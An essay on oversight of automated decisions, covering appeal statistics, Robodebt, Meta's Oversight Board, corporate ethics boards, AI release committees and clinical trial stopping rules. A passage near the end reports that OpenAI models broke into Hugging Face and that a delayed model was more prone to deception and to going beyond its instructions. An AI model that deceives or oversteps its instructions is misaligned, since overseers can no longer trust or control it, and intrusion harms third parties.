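Some of the most detailed appeal figures come from US health insurers, which have to report them to the government. The figures cover all refusals and don't identify the ones in which software played a part. KFF analysed cases in which insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where people buy their own cover, refused to pay for treatment that patients had already had. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) examines cases in which the private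 insurers that cover many older and disabled Americans refused to approve treatment in advance.

| 2024 | HealthCare.gov, after treatment | Medicare Advantage, before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 34% | 80.7% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | About 0.1% | About 9% |

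The HealthCare.gov column covers only doctors and hospitals that have a contract with the insurer. KFF's 34% is slightly uncertain because its published counts give 37%, but with either figure, about 999 of every 1,000 refusals were not overturned.

Patients didn't necessarily lose money on every refused claim. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a doctor's office can sometimes fix these by filing a new claim. The old claim still counts as refused even if the insurer pays the new one. Only 5% of the reasons concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. The largest category, at 36%, was "other", so even the regulator can't tell why insurers refused many of the claims.

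Very few people went on to an outside reviewer. KFF counted at least 5,881 such appeals from HealthCare.gov plans, or roughly one for every 14,000 refusals. It couldn't calculate how many succeeded because the government withholds small counts.

In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025, the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov, neither of which has automatic outside review.

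The suggestion is plausible, since an insurer that expects outside review has a reason to concede weak cases early. But the three markets cover different patients and treatments, and outside review can't be the whole explanation, because UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid without it, while Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage with it.

The 67% for 2025 isn't evidence of a fall from 80.7% in 2024, either, because the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by the number of people each insurer covers.

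### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People who are refused choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case are probably more likely to do so. An 80% overturn rate on appeal therefore doesn't show that 80% of all refusals are wrong.

In the example office, 20 wrongly refused claimants appeal and 16 win. The overturn rate also depends on how many of the 800 rightly refused claimants appeal. Assume that they all lose:

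| Rightly refused claimants who appeal | Total appeals | Appeals that succeed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 16 (2%) | 36 | 16 | 44% |
| 80 (10%) | 100 | 16 | 16% |

In every row, 20% of the refusals are wrong. In general, if e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, w the share of those who win, and b the share of rightly refused people who appeal, then

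overturn rate = (e × a × w) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

An outsider usually knows only the overturn rate and the number of appeals, which isn't enough to work out what share of refusals were wrong. If an office refuses 1,000 people and 16 of 20 appeals succeed, it could have wrongly refused 20 people, all of whom appealed, or 900 people, of whom only 20 appealed.

If every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, at least 9% of the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong. Even this minimum may be too high, because KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a refusal after receiving documents that were missing from the original request, in which case the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. The figures give no useful maximum, since nobody rechecked the 88.5% of refusals that patients did not appeal. Someone would have to reopen a random sample of those to find their error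 rate, as state auditors do with refused food benefits.

The same caution applies to social media. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the platforms' decisions when it could review the content. These disputes came from people who cared enough to complain to an outside body, so they are a poor guide to the platforms' other decisions.

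Companies can make the opposite mistake by choosing a denominator that makes errors look rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But Meta never tried to remove most of that content, so the figure doesn't show what share of removals are mistaken, which is what a user whose post has disappeared would want to know. If users produced 200 billion posts, comments and other items, 0.1% would be 200 million mistaken removals.

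Appeals are more useful for detecting problems than for measuring the overall error rate. An office that loses ten appeals in a month because of out-of-date addresses has good reason to suspect its address data. But this helps only if someone reads the reasons for the losses and is willing to act on them.

### Robodebt

For about three years, a tribunal in Australia ruled against the government's method of calculating welfare debts before the government stopped using it. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

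The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, launched the scheme in 2015. The scheme compared the annual income in a person's tax records with the income they had reported while receiving benefits. If the two didn't match, the system could divide the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and use the result to calculate how much the person had supposedly been overpaid.

Australia averaged a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost the job would seem to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they spent out of work and on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

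The department had used averaging before. IPAA Queensland, a professional body for public servants, explains in *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) that the department had never done so on this scale, over such long periods or with so much automation. Previously, staff had usually treated a mismatch as a lead to investigate, and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the system could use the average.

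The human check therefore disappeared where it mattered most. An employee with the payroll records could have seen that the recipient had no job in those fortnights. Instead, the recipient had to prove it, often without the power or documents to do so.

The scheme was also unlawful. Benefit rates depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, reports the commission's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records the minister Bill Shorten telling parliament that the initial legal advice had been against the scheme. Shorten's party had opposed the government responsible, but the commission's findings support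 his account on this point.

#### Why the tribunal's decisions did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. From 2016, some of its members decided that averaging could not justify a debt. They examined the law and the evidence and corrected the mistake for the people who had appealed.

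But a tribunal member could decide only the case in front of them and could not order the department to stop averaging other people's incomes. The department continued the practice. It "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", the commission found, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

The tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier, so a claimant in Perth had no easy way to learn that someone in Sydney had won with the same argument. The cases would have become public if either of the two departments had appealed to the second tier, but neither did. By not appealing, the government gave up one debt per loss and avoided the risk of a public ruling against the whole scheme.

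Other checks failed besides the tribunal. Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also examines the roles of government lawyers, the ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, and the information commissioner. Some of the blame lies with officials, because the commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). A more watchful ombudsman might have helped, but it is hard for any outside check to work when officials conceal the legal advice.

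The scheme ended after recipients went to the Federal Court with the help of a public legal service. Madeleine Masterton brought the first case, and the department cut her debt to zero before the court could rule on averaging. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt had no lawful basis, and the court made orders to that effect. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero and settled a class action. The judge who approved the settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

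#### Correcting the rule

Masterton's case shows how correcting one decision can protect a bad rule from legal challenge. The department cancelled her debt, which left her with much less to sue over but did not change anyone else's debt.

The example office could fall into the same habit without being dishonest. Suppose 120 of its 200 wrong refusals come from one out-of-date address file. At the rates in the example, appeals would correct about 10 of these. If the office only pays those 10 claimants, the other 110 get nothing and the file causes more wrong refusals next month. Replacing the file and reopening every refusal that relied on it would help all 120, including those who never appealed.

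To do this, the office would have to record why it lost each appeal and assign someone to look for similar cases. It could also adopt a rule that, when it loses on a point of law, it must either appeal or change its practice. The commission recommended similar measures, including a system to bring important tribunal decisions to the department's attention. The Australian Government's *Government response* accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

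Accepting a recommendation is easier than changing how an agency works. After the Royal Commission reported, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* pointed out that debt letters still gave little information about why or how someone owed money. Some decisions to suspend payments were also still automated. A person who gets one of these letters will struggle at the second step of an appeal, however good the tribunal is.

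### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for the Oversight Board, a standing body that can decide appeals and comment on the rules behind them. Meta announced the board in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members include academics, journalists and former politicians.

Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals before turning to the Oversight Board (Oversight Board, 2024). The board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta can also refer cases to it. Meta must carry out the board's decision on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so could break the law. The board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules and systems. Meta has 60 days to reply to these but can refuse them.

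Like the Australian tribunal, the board has the final say on the case but can't change the rule. The main differences are that the board publishes its reasoning and Meta has to respond publicly.

The board hears only a tiny share of cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or one decision for roughly every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65, 31 were short "summary" decisions, which the board issues when Meta reverses itself after learning that the board is interested in the case. Meta could presumably have found many of these mistakes on its own.

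The board decides too few cases to help many users individually, but it can do some good by choosing cases that reveal a wider problem. One of its best choices concerned a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. A human reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and Meta's software then removed it whenever anyone posted it. In its 2022 decision, the board reported that 215 people had appealed and 98% had won. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank, and the software kept removing it, until the board took up the case.

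The board urged Meta to remove such images from the bank quickly and to recheck those with many successful appeals. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a way to detect surges of wrongly matched content. The Australian department failed to make comparable changes in response to its tribunal losses.

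#### Who counts the recommendations

The board's five-year report says Meta "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, but the board's own records don't support such a strong claim. Its annual report sorts the recommendations by how good the evidence is, and Meta publishes a separate count.

| Who counted, and when | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, August 2025 | Published information shows that Meta fully carried out the recommendation | 19% |
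| Oversight Board, August 2025 | Published information shows that Meta carried it out at least in part | 34% |
| Oversight Board, August 2025 | As above, plus reported progress and work that Meta says it has done or already does | 77% |
| Meta, December 2025 | Meta has committed to carrying it out or to exploring whether it can | 80% |

The board's percentages here are based on the 315 recommendations in its table. For the third row, the board itself reports 74% of 317 recommendations. Meta counts 326 recommendations.

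The 34% is the most useful figure because anyone can check the evidence behind it. It may be too low, since Meta could have made changes without publishing proof. Meta's 80% is a poor measure of what changed, because it counts a promise to explore an idea the same as a finished reform. Meta's status list for the second half of 2025 is more informative. Of the 89 recommendations on it, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term projects and Meta planned no further updates on the other two.

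Both organisations have a reason to prefer a high number, because Meta wants to look accountable and the board wants to show that it is worth its cost. The board's funding comes through a trust, and Meta can't take back what it has already committed, but the board depends on Meta to renew it. In May 2026 Meta extended the funding to 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

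A completed recommendation also doesn't prove that users are better off. The board has tried to measure this for the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had removed posts that used it to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule on the board's advice, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The change very likely allowed more legitimate speech, but the board compared two periods without a control group, so some of the rise could have come from events in the Middle East that gave people more reason to use the word.

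Meta's Oversight Board reviewed individual posts from the start, but decisions to disable whole accounts were out of its reach for years. It took up Meta's approach to them only in the second half of 2025. In June, Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the board's review had raised "due process concerns".

Similar mistakes can also recur after Meta changes its systems. Meta's cross-check programme gives prominent accounts an extra human review before Meta acts against them. The board made 32 recommendations about the programme, and Meta made several changes in response. In October 2026 the board criticised Meta for wrongly removing an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and for restricting advertising accounts linked to President Lula during Brazil's election campaign. According to IANS's *Oversight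 Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the board asked why the accounts had not been in cross-check.

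## Whether a board's findings change what the organisation does

A review board's finding has no effect until somebody acts on it. Suppose the example office's board discovers that an out-of-date address file is causing wrong refusals. The discovery helps claimants only if five things are true:

- The office told the board about the system while there was still time to change it.
- The board can see the evidence itself.
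- The board can stop or delay the system, or persuade someone who can.
- The board keeps its members and budget after giving unwelcome advice.
- Somebody checks later that the office did what the board asked.

If each of these five conditions held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The second condition was not met when the West Midlands police committee judged a violence model by results from faulty code. Several technology companies have had problems with the others.

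### Boards that companies bypassed or closed

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. A year later it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for such drones to stop school shootings. The board had not reviewed their use in schools. Members heard of the announcement shortly beforehand and asked the company to hold back, but it went ahead.

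Within days Smith paused the project and nine members resigned. Smith said the drone was an idea and a long way from being a product. The public protest probably did more to stop the project than the board's vote, but members who have resigned can't protest that way again. Axon set up a new advisory council, and it followed the 2019 advice only for as long as it chose to. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith called it early field research. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or testing.

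An organisation can also bypass a board whose approval it needs if nobody enforces the requirement. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though it said approval came later.

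The test was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. But according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 account, one of OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee, not from management. Microsoft and OpenAI could have prevented the breach with a technical control, such as release software that won't launch a model without a recorded approval.

Meta has replaced much of its human review with software. Its staff used to check new features for privacy and safety risks before launch. In May 2025 NPR reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these checks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still relied on people for new or complex issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that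 Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk team, saying that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

There is a good case for automating some of these checks. A change to a button's colour doesn't need human review, and software applies a rule more consistently than tired people do. But the product team supplies the answers that determine whether a person reviews a change. As an invented example, if Meta made 10,000 such checks a year, automated 9,000 of them and wrongly rated 2% of those as low-risk, 180 risky features would launch without human review.

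Google's external AI council closed before it had reviewed anything. On 26 March 2019 Google named eight outside advisers, who were to meet four times that year. One withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

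In *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, Drukarch and Viktorova attribute the failure of Google's council to two causes: Google was not open about how it chose the members, and the council had no structure that gave it authority. The first explanation is convincing, but the second is harder to support because the council closed before anyone could find out whether Google would follow its advice.

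### Who can delay a release at an AI developer

The companies that build the most capable AI models have committees that assess whether a model is too dangerous to release, but these committees have different powers. In the 2025 versions of the companies' safety policies, Google DeepMind had bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the plan for handling a model that reached a danger threshold. Anthropic instead gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer".

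The Safety Advisory Group, one of OpenAI's two committees, advises the company's leadership, which appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reads reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

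OpenAI's board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if it met the company's own risk thresholds. In November 2025, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever used its powers.

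OpenAI has delayed models. On 7 August 2026 it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and would slow its development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Around the same time, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, and says the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

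OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and later that month called off the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the successor "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

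These delays were costly, so the company's safety process clearly affected its decisions. But neither the August post nor Jain's reported statement credits either committee with the decision. The advisory group may have recommended each delay, or executives may have acted on the researchers' warnings before any committee met. An outsider can't tell which, so they can't tell whether the company would still delay under executives who cared less about safety.

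Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. Any company loses customers by holding back a model, and a competitor may use the delay to get ahead. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Some outside checks now exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, commits the company not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. In November 2026, four outside research groups began assessing OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access matters more if the company's own assessors are losing influence, which is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team*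 (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Research money that depends on a review

Stanford University tried giving a board control over grant money. Its Ethics and Society Review covers harm that research might do to society, which a research ethics board normally doesn't consider. Researchers applying for certain grants write a statement of the risks and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The university does not release the money until the process is complete.

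Bernstein and colleagues (2021) evaluated the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. The concerns it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey, all the researchers who responded were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. That 58% corresponds to 15 of 26 people, and its margin of error runs from 37% to 77%.

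This is better evidence than a count of completed reviews, because it concerns changes to the work. A majority is also a high share for researchers who had already written their proposals. But the figure reflects the researchers' own opinions, and people who depend on the university for grants have a reason to be polite about its review. No comparison group received money without a review, and nobody measured whether the finished projects did less harm. The evaluation also can't separate the effect of the panel's advice from that of having to write the statement.

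The condition on funding solves several of the problems in the company cases. Because the researchers need the money, the panel hears of a project before it starts, and they have to answer its questions. But the panel loses most of its influence once the university has paid, and a project can change a great deal in two years.

### What decades of research ethics boards show

Research ethics boards have had legal power over studies in the United States since the 1970s, but there is little evidence on whether the boards work. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found plenty about their structure, speed and disagreements, but no study that measured how well they protected participants. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the responsible agencies inspected relatively few of the country's roughly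 2,300 boards and had not assessed whether the boards were effective.

Review boards often disagree about identical proposals. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk study to the boards of 43 veterans' health facilities. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Differences between the sites' patients can hardly explain such a range, so whether the study went ahead depended partly on which board received it.

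In a 2009 undercover test, the GAO invented a surgical gel, a company to make it and a risky plan to test it on people, then sent the plan to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast closed later that year. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the method is worth copying. An organisation could submit a fictitious system with a serious fault to its own review board, much as airports plant images of weapons among X-rays of bags.

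Research ethics boards may still be useful. Researchers may drop dangerous plans because they expect a board to refuse them, and a study of submitted proposals would miss this effect. It is also hard to imagine a modern board approving the Tuskegee study. But the lack of evidence after 50 years suggests that data about AI review boards will not appear unless people deliberately collect it.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

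Clinical trials use another kind of board, the data monitoring committee, which has much better evidence. In many drug trials, neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, but the committee can see each group's results while the trial is running. Before the trial starts, the committee and the researchers agree on which outcomes to watch, when to look at them, and how large a difference would justify stopping.

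In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In April 1989 the committee monitoring the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial saw that 56 of 730 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving those two drugs. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected about 1.5 deaths with the drugs and 0.6 without them, a difference too small to notice. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a committee that checked only for that would have judged them successful.

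The committee agrees on its threshold in advance partly because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If it checked the data five times, and stopped the trial whenever it saw a difference so large that luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of two identical treatments. One common rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, therefore allows the committee to stop a trial early only if luck alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 trials.

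The example office could write a similar rule, with managers agreeing to it before they know how embarrassing a pause would be. Suppose the office would tolerate an error rate of 5% among its refusals. Each month, auditors would reopen 200 random refusals, and the office would pause the model if 20 or more were wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% a month, or 3% a year. If the true rate has risen to 12%, the chance of a pause in the first month is 84%.

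Monitoring committees can usually only make recommendations. Sponsors normally follow them, because a company that continued a trial after its committee warned of extra deaths would have to explain this to regulators and ethics boards. An advisory board can therefore have influence if it has strong evidence, a rule that everyone accepted beforehand and an outside authority that will hear about its advice.

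OpenAI's framework has part of this design, because it sets capability thresholds in advance and requires safeguards once a model crosses them. But OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can revise the framework. It also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the competitor. A drug company would find it much harder to persuade a regulator if it loosened its stopping rule because a competitor had done so.

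The comparison with trials has limits. A trial assigns patients to groups at random, so a difference in deaths is probably due to the drug, but a benefits office rarely has such a comparison, and many harms are harder to count than deaths. Nobody has randomly assigned trials to run with or without a committee. Stopping a trial early can also exaggerate a drug's benefit, because a committee is most likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. Bassler and colleagues (2010) found that trials stopped early for benefit reported much larger effects than similar trials that ran to the end.

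### Comparing organisations with and without boards

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the rate of wrong decisions in organisations with and without review boards. The people Hadley and colleagues interviewed couldn't say what would count as success for their own boards.

For the public sector, the review by Gagua and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, but the 21 studies it covers are mostly case studies. It identified 75 measures that public bodies had taken, from audits to citizens' panels. Changes to internal governance, such as ethics boards and staff training, appeared with better transparency in 12 cases and better accountability in 9, but with gaps in accountability in 16. The same measure could bring both an improvement and a gap, for example when a new board made discussions more open but left staff unsure who was responsible for the decision.

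These are counts of what researchers described, so we can learn little from them about the size of any effect, and nothing about what would have happened without the measure. The more useful finding is that boards did better where they had clear roles and worse where they lacked power, started late or had no clear means of enforcement. In one employment service, experts who checked the system every quarter made it fairer.

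A survey published by the accounting firm EY in October 2025 found that large companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees for AI were more likely to report gains in revenue and savings. This is weak evidence that the committees caused the gains, because well-run companies are more likely both to have a committee and to do well. EY also sells advice on AI governance. Gains in revenue and savings also don't show that a company treats its applicants fairly.

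A large government could run a better study. Suppose 40 departments were due to get a review board over two years. The government could choose the order at random and have auditors reopen the same number of decisions in each department every quarter. The departments still waiting would show what happens without a board.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Some critics think that requiring a person to review individual decisions does more harm than having no such rule. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasised that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

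Green argues that all three approaches assume, without testing it, that people can oversee an algorithm. Most of the evidence is against this. In London, police officers using live face recognition thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. In Kentucky, judges overrode an algorithm more harshly when defendants were Black. The job is also a poor match for an agency's staff, who must judge the predictions of an algorithm that the agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

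Green also argues that if people can't correct a bad algorithm, requiring them to oversee it makes it look safe without making it safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing, with a list of warnings about its flaws, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Green considers this circular, because the score has a purpose only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

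Oversight rules also shift blame to lower-level staff. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said face recognition had not failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

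Green would replace these rules with a review of the institution's decision to use an algorithm. An agency would first have to show in writing that the use is acceptable at all, since better accuracy can't fix a system that violates people's rights. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable:

| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
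|---|---|---|
| Unreliable algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| Reliable algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

In the top left and bottom right cells, the algorithm may assist people only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Wherever the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must test people and the algorithm together before launch, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. It must also plan how to monitor them afterwards.

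In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report. Green models this stage on a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. If an approved system later harms people, critics can hold the leaders who justified it to their written claims.

### How well the argument holds up

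People can oversee algorithms effectively in some cases. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many cases in which the tool had underestimated the risk to a child, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that people improve accuracy in tasks they do better than the AI. Nobody could have predicted these results from a law or a job description, so an organisation has to test its own staff on its own system, as Green proposes.

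Such tests are practical, as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment showed. But laboratory results may not hold in the office, because people may treat real cases differently, as the university admissions officers seem to have done. Green's second round of tests, with the real staff, therefore matters more than the first.

Lawmakers have since become more specific about what counts as real review, but they have not closed the gap that Green describes. None of the four legal tests compared earlier depends on whether the reviewer notices errors, so a lender could pass them all with trained, well-informed staff who miss most of the wrong refusals.

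Good recent evidence also supports Green's claim that human oversight makes it easier to approve a system. The US personnel office's guidance on hiring software generally excuses agencies from the tests for high-impact AI if an official independently examines the result. But it is hard to know how often such rules change what an agency does, because without a human reviewer some agencies would have dropped their algorithm and others would have let it decide alone.

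The most serious objection is that a board can rubber-stamp systems as easily as a caseworker can claims. Coast IRB approved a fictitious product, and Axon's board could not stop an announcement. Requiring an elected body's approval adds authority, but that body can still reject the board's advice. In 2023 San Diego's privacy advisory board voted against a police plan for streetlights with cameras and number-plate readers, and the city council approved the plan anyway. Canada has required federal agencies to assess automated decision systems since 2019. Gagua and colleagues found that the rule increased transparency, but weak enforcement and limited adoption within agencies led to biased testing.

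Elected bodies also have limited time. If a legislature spent half a day on each of the more than 3,600 AI uses that US federal agencies listed for 2025, it would need more than 1,800 days. Green would limit the process to high-stakes systems, but someone would have to decide which systems those are, and agencies would still have the same reason to rate their own systems as low-risk.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is probably the best real test of Green's idea, although the city did not set out to follow it. The city tested the model before relying on it, and elected politicians stopped it when the city could not show that it was fair. But this took more than four years and left welfare applicants with caseworkers who had also shown biases. Green recognises that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the existing practice, but the proposed process doesn't require an agency to examine that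 practice in the same way, which protects it however bad it is.

Financial regulators have begun to share some of Green's doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This fits Green's view that the people who choose a system should answer for it. But an accountable executive still needs some way to learn that the system is making mistakes, and at a bank that refuses thousands of loans a day, that means paying someone to recheck a sample of the refusals.
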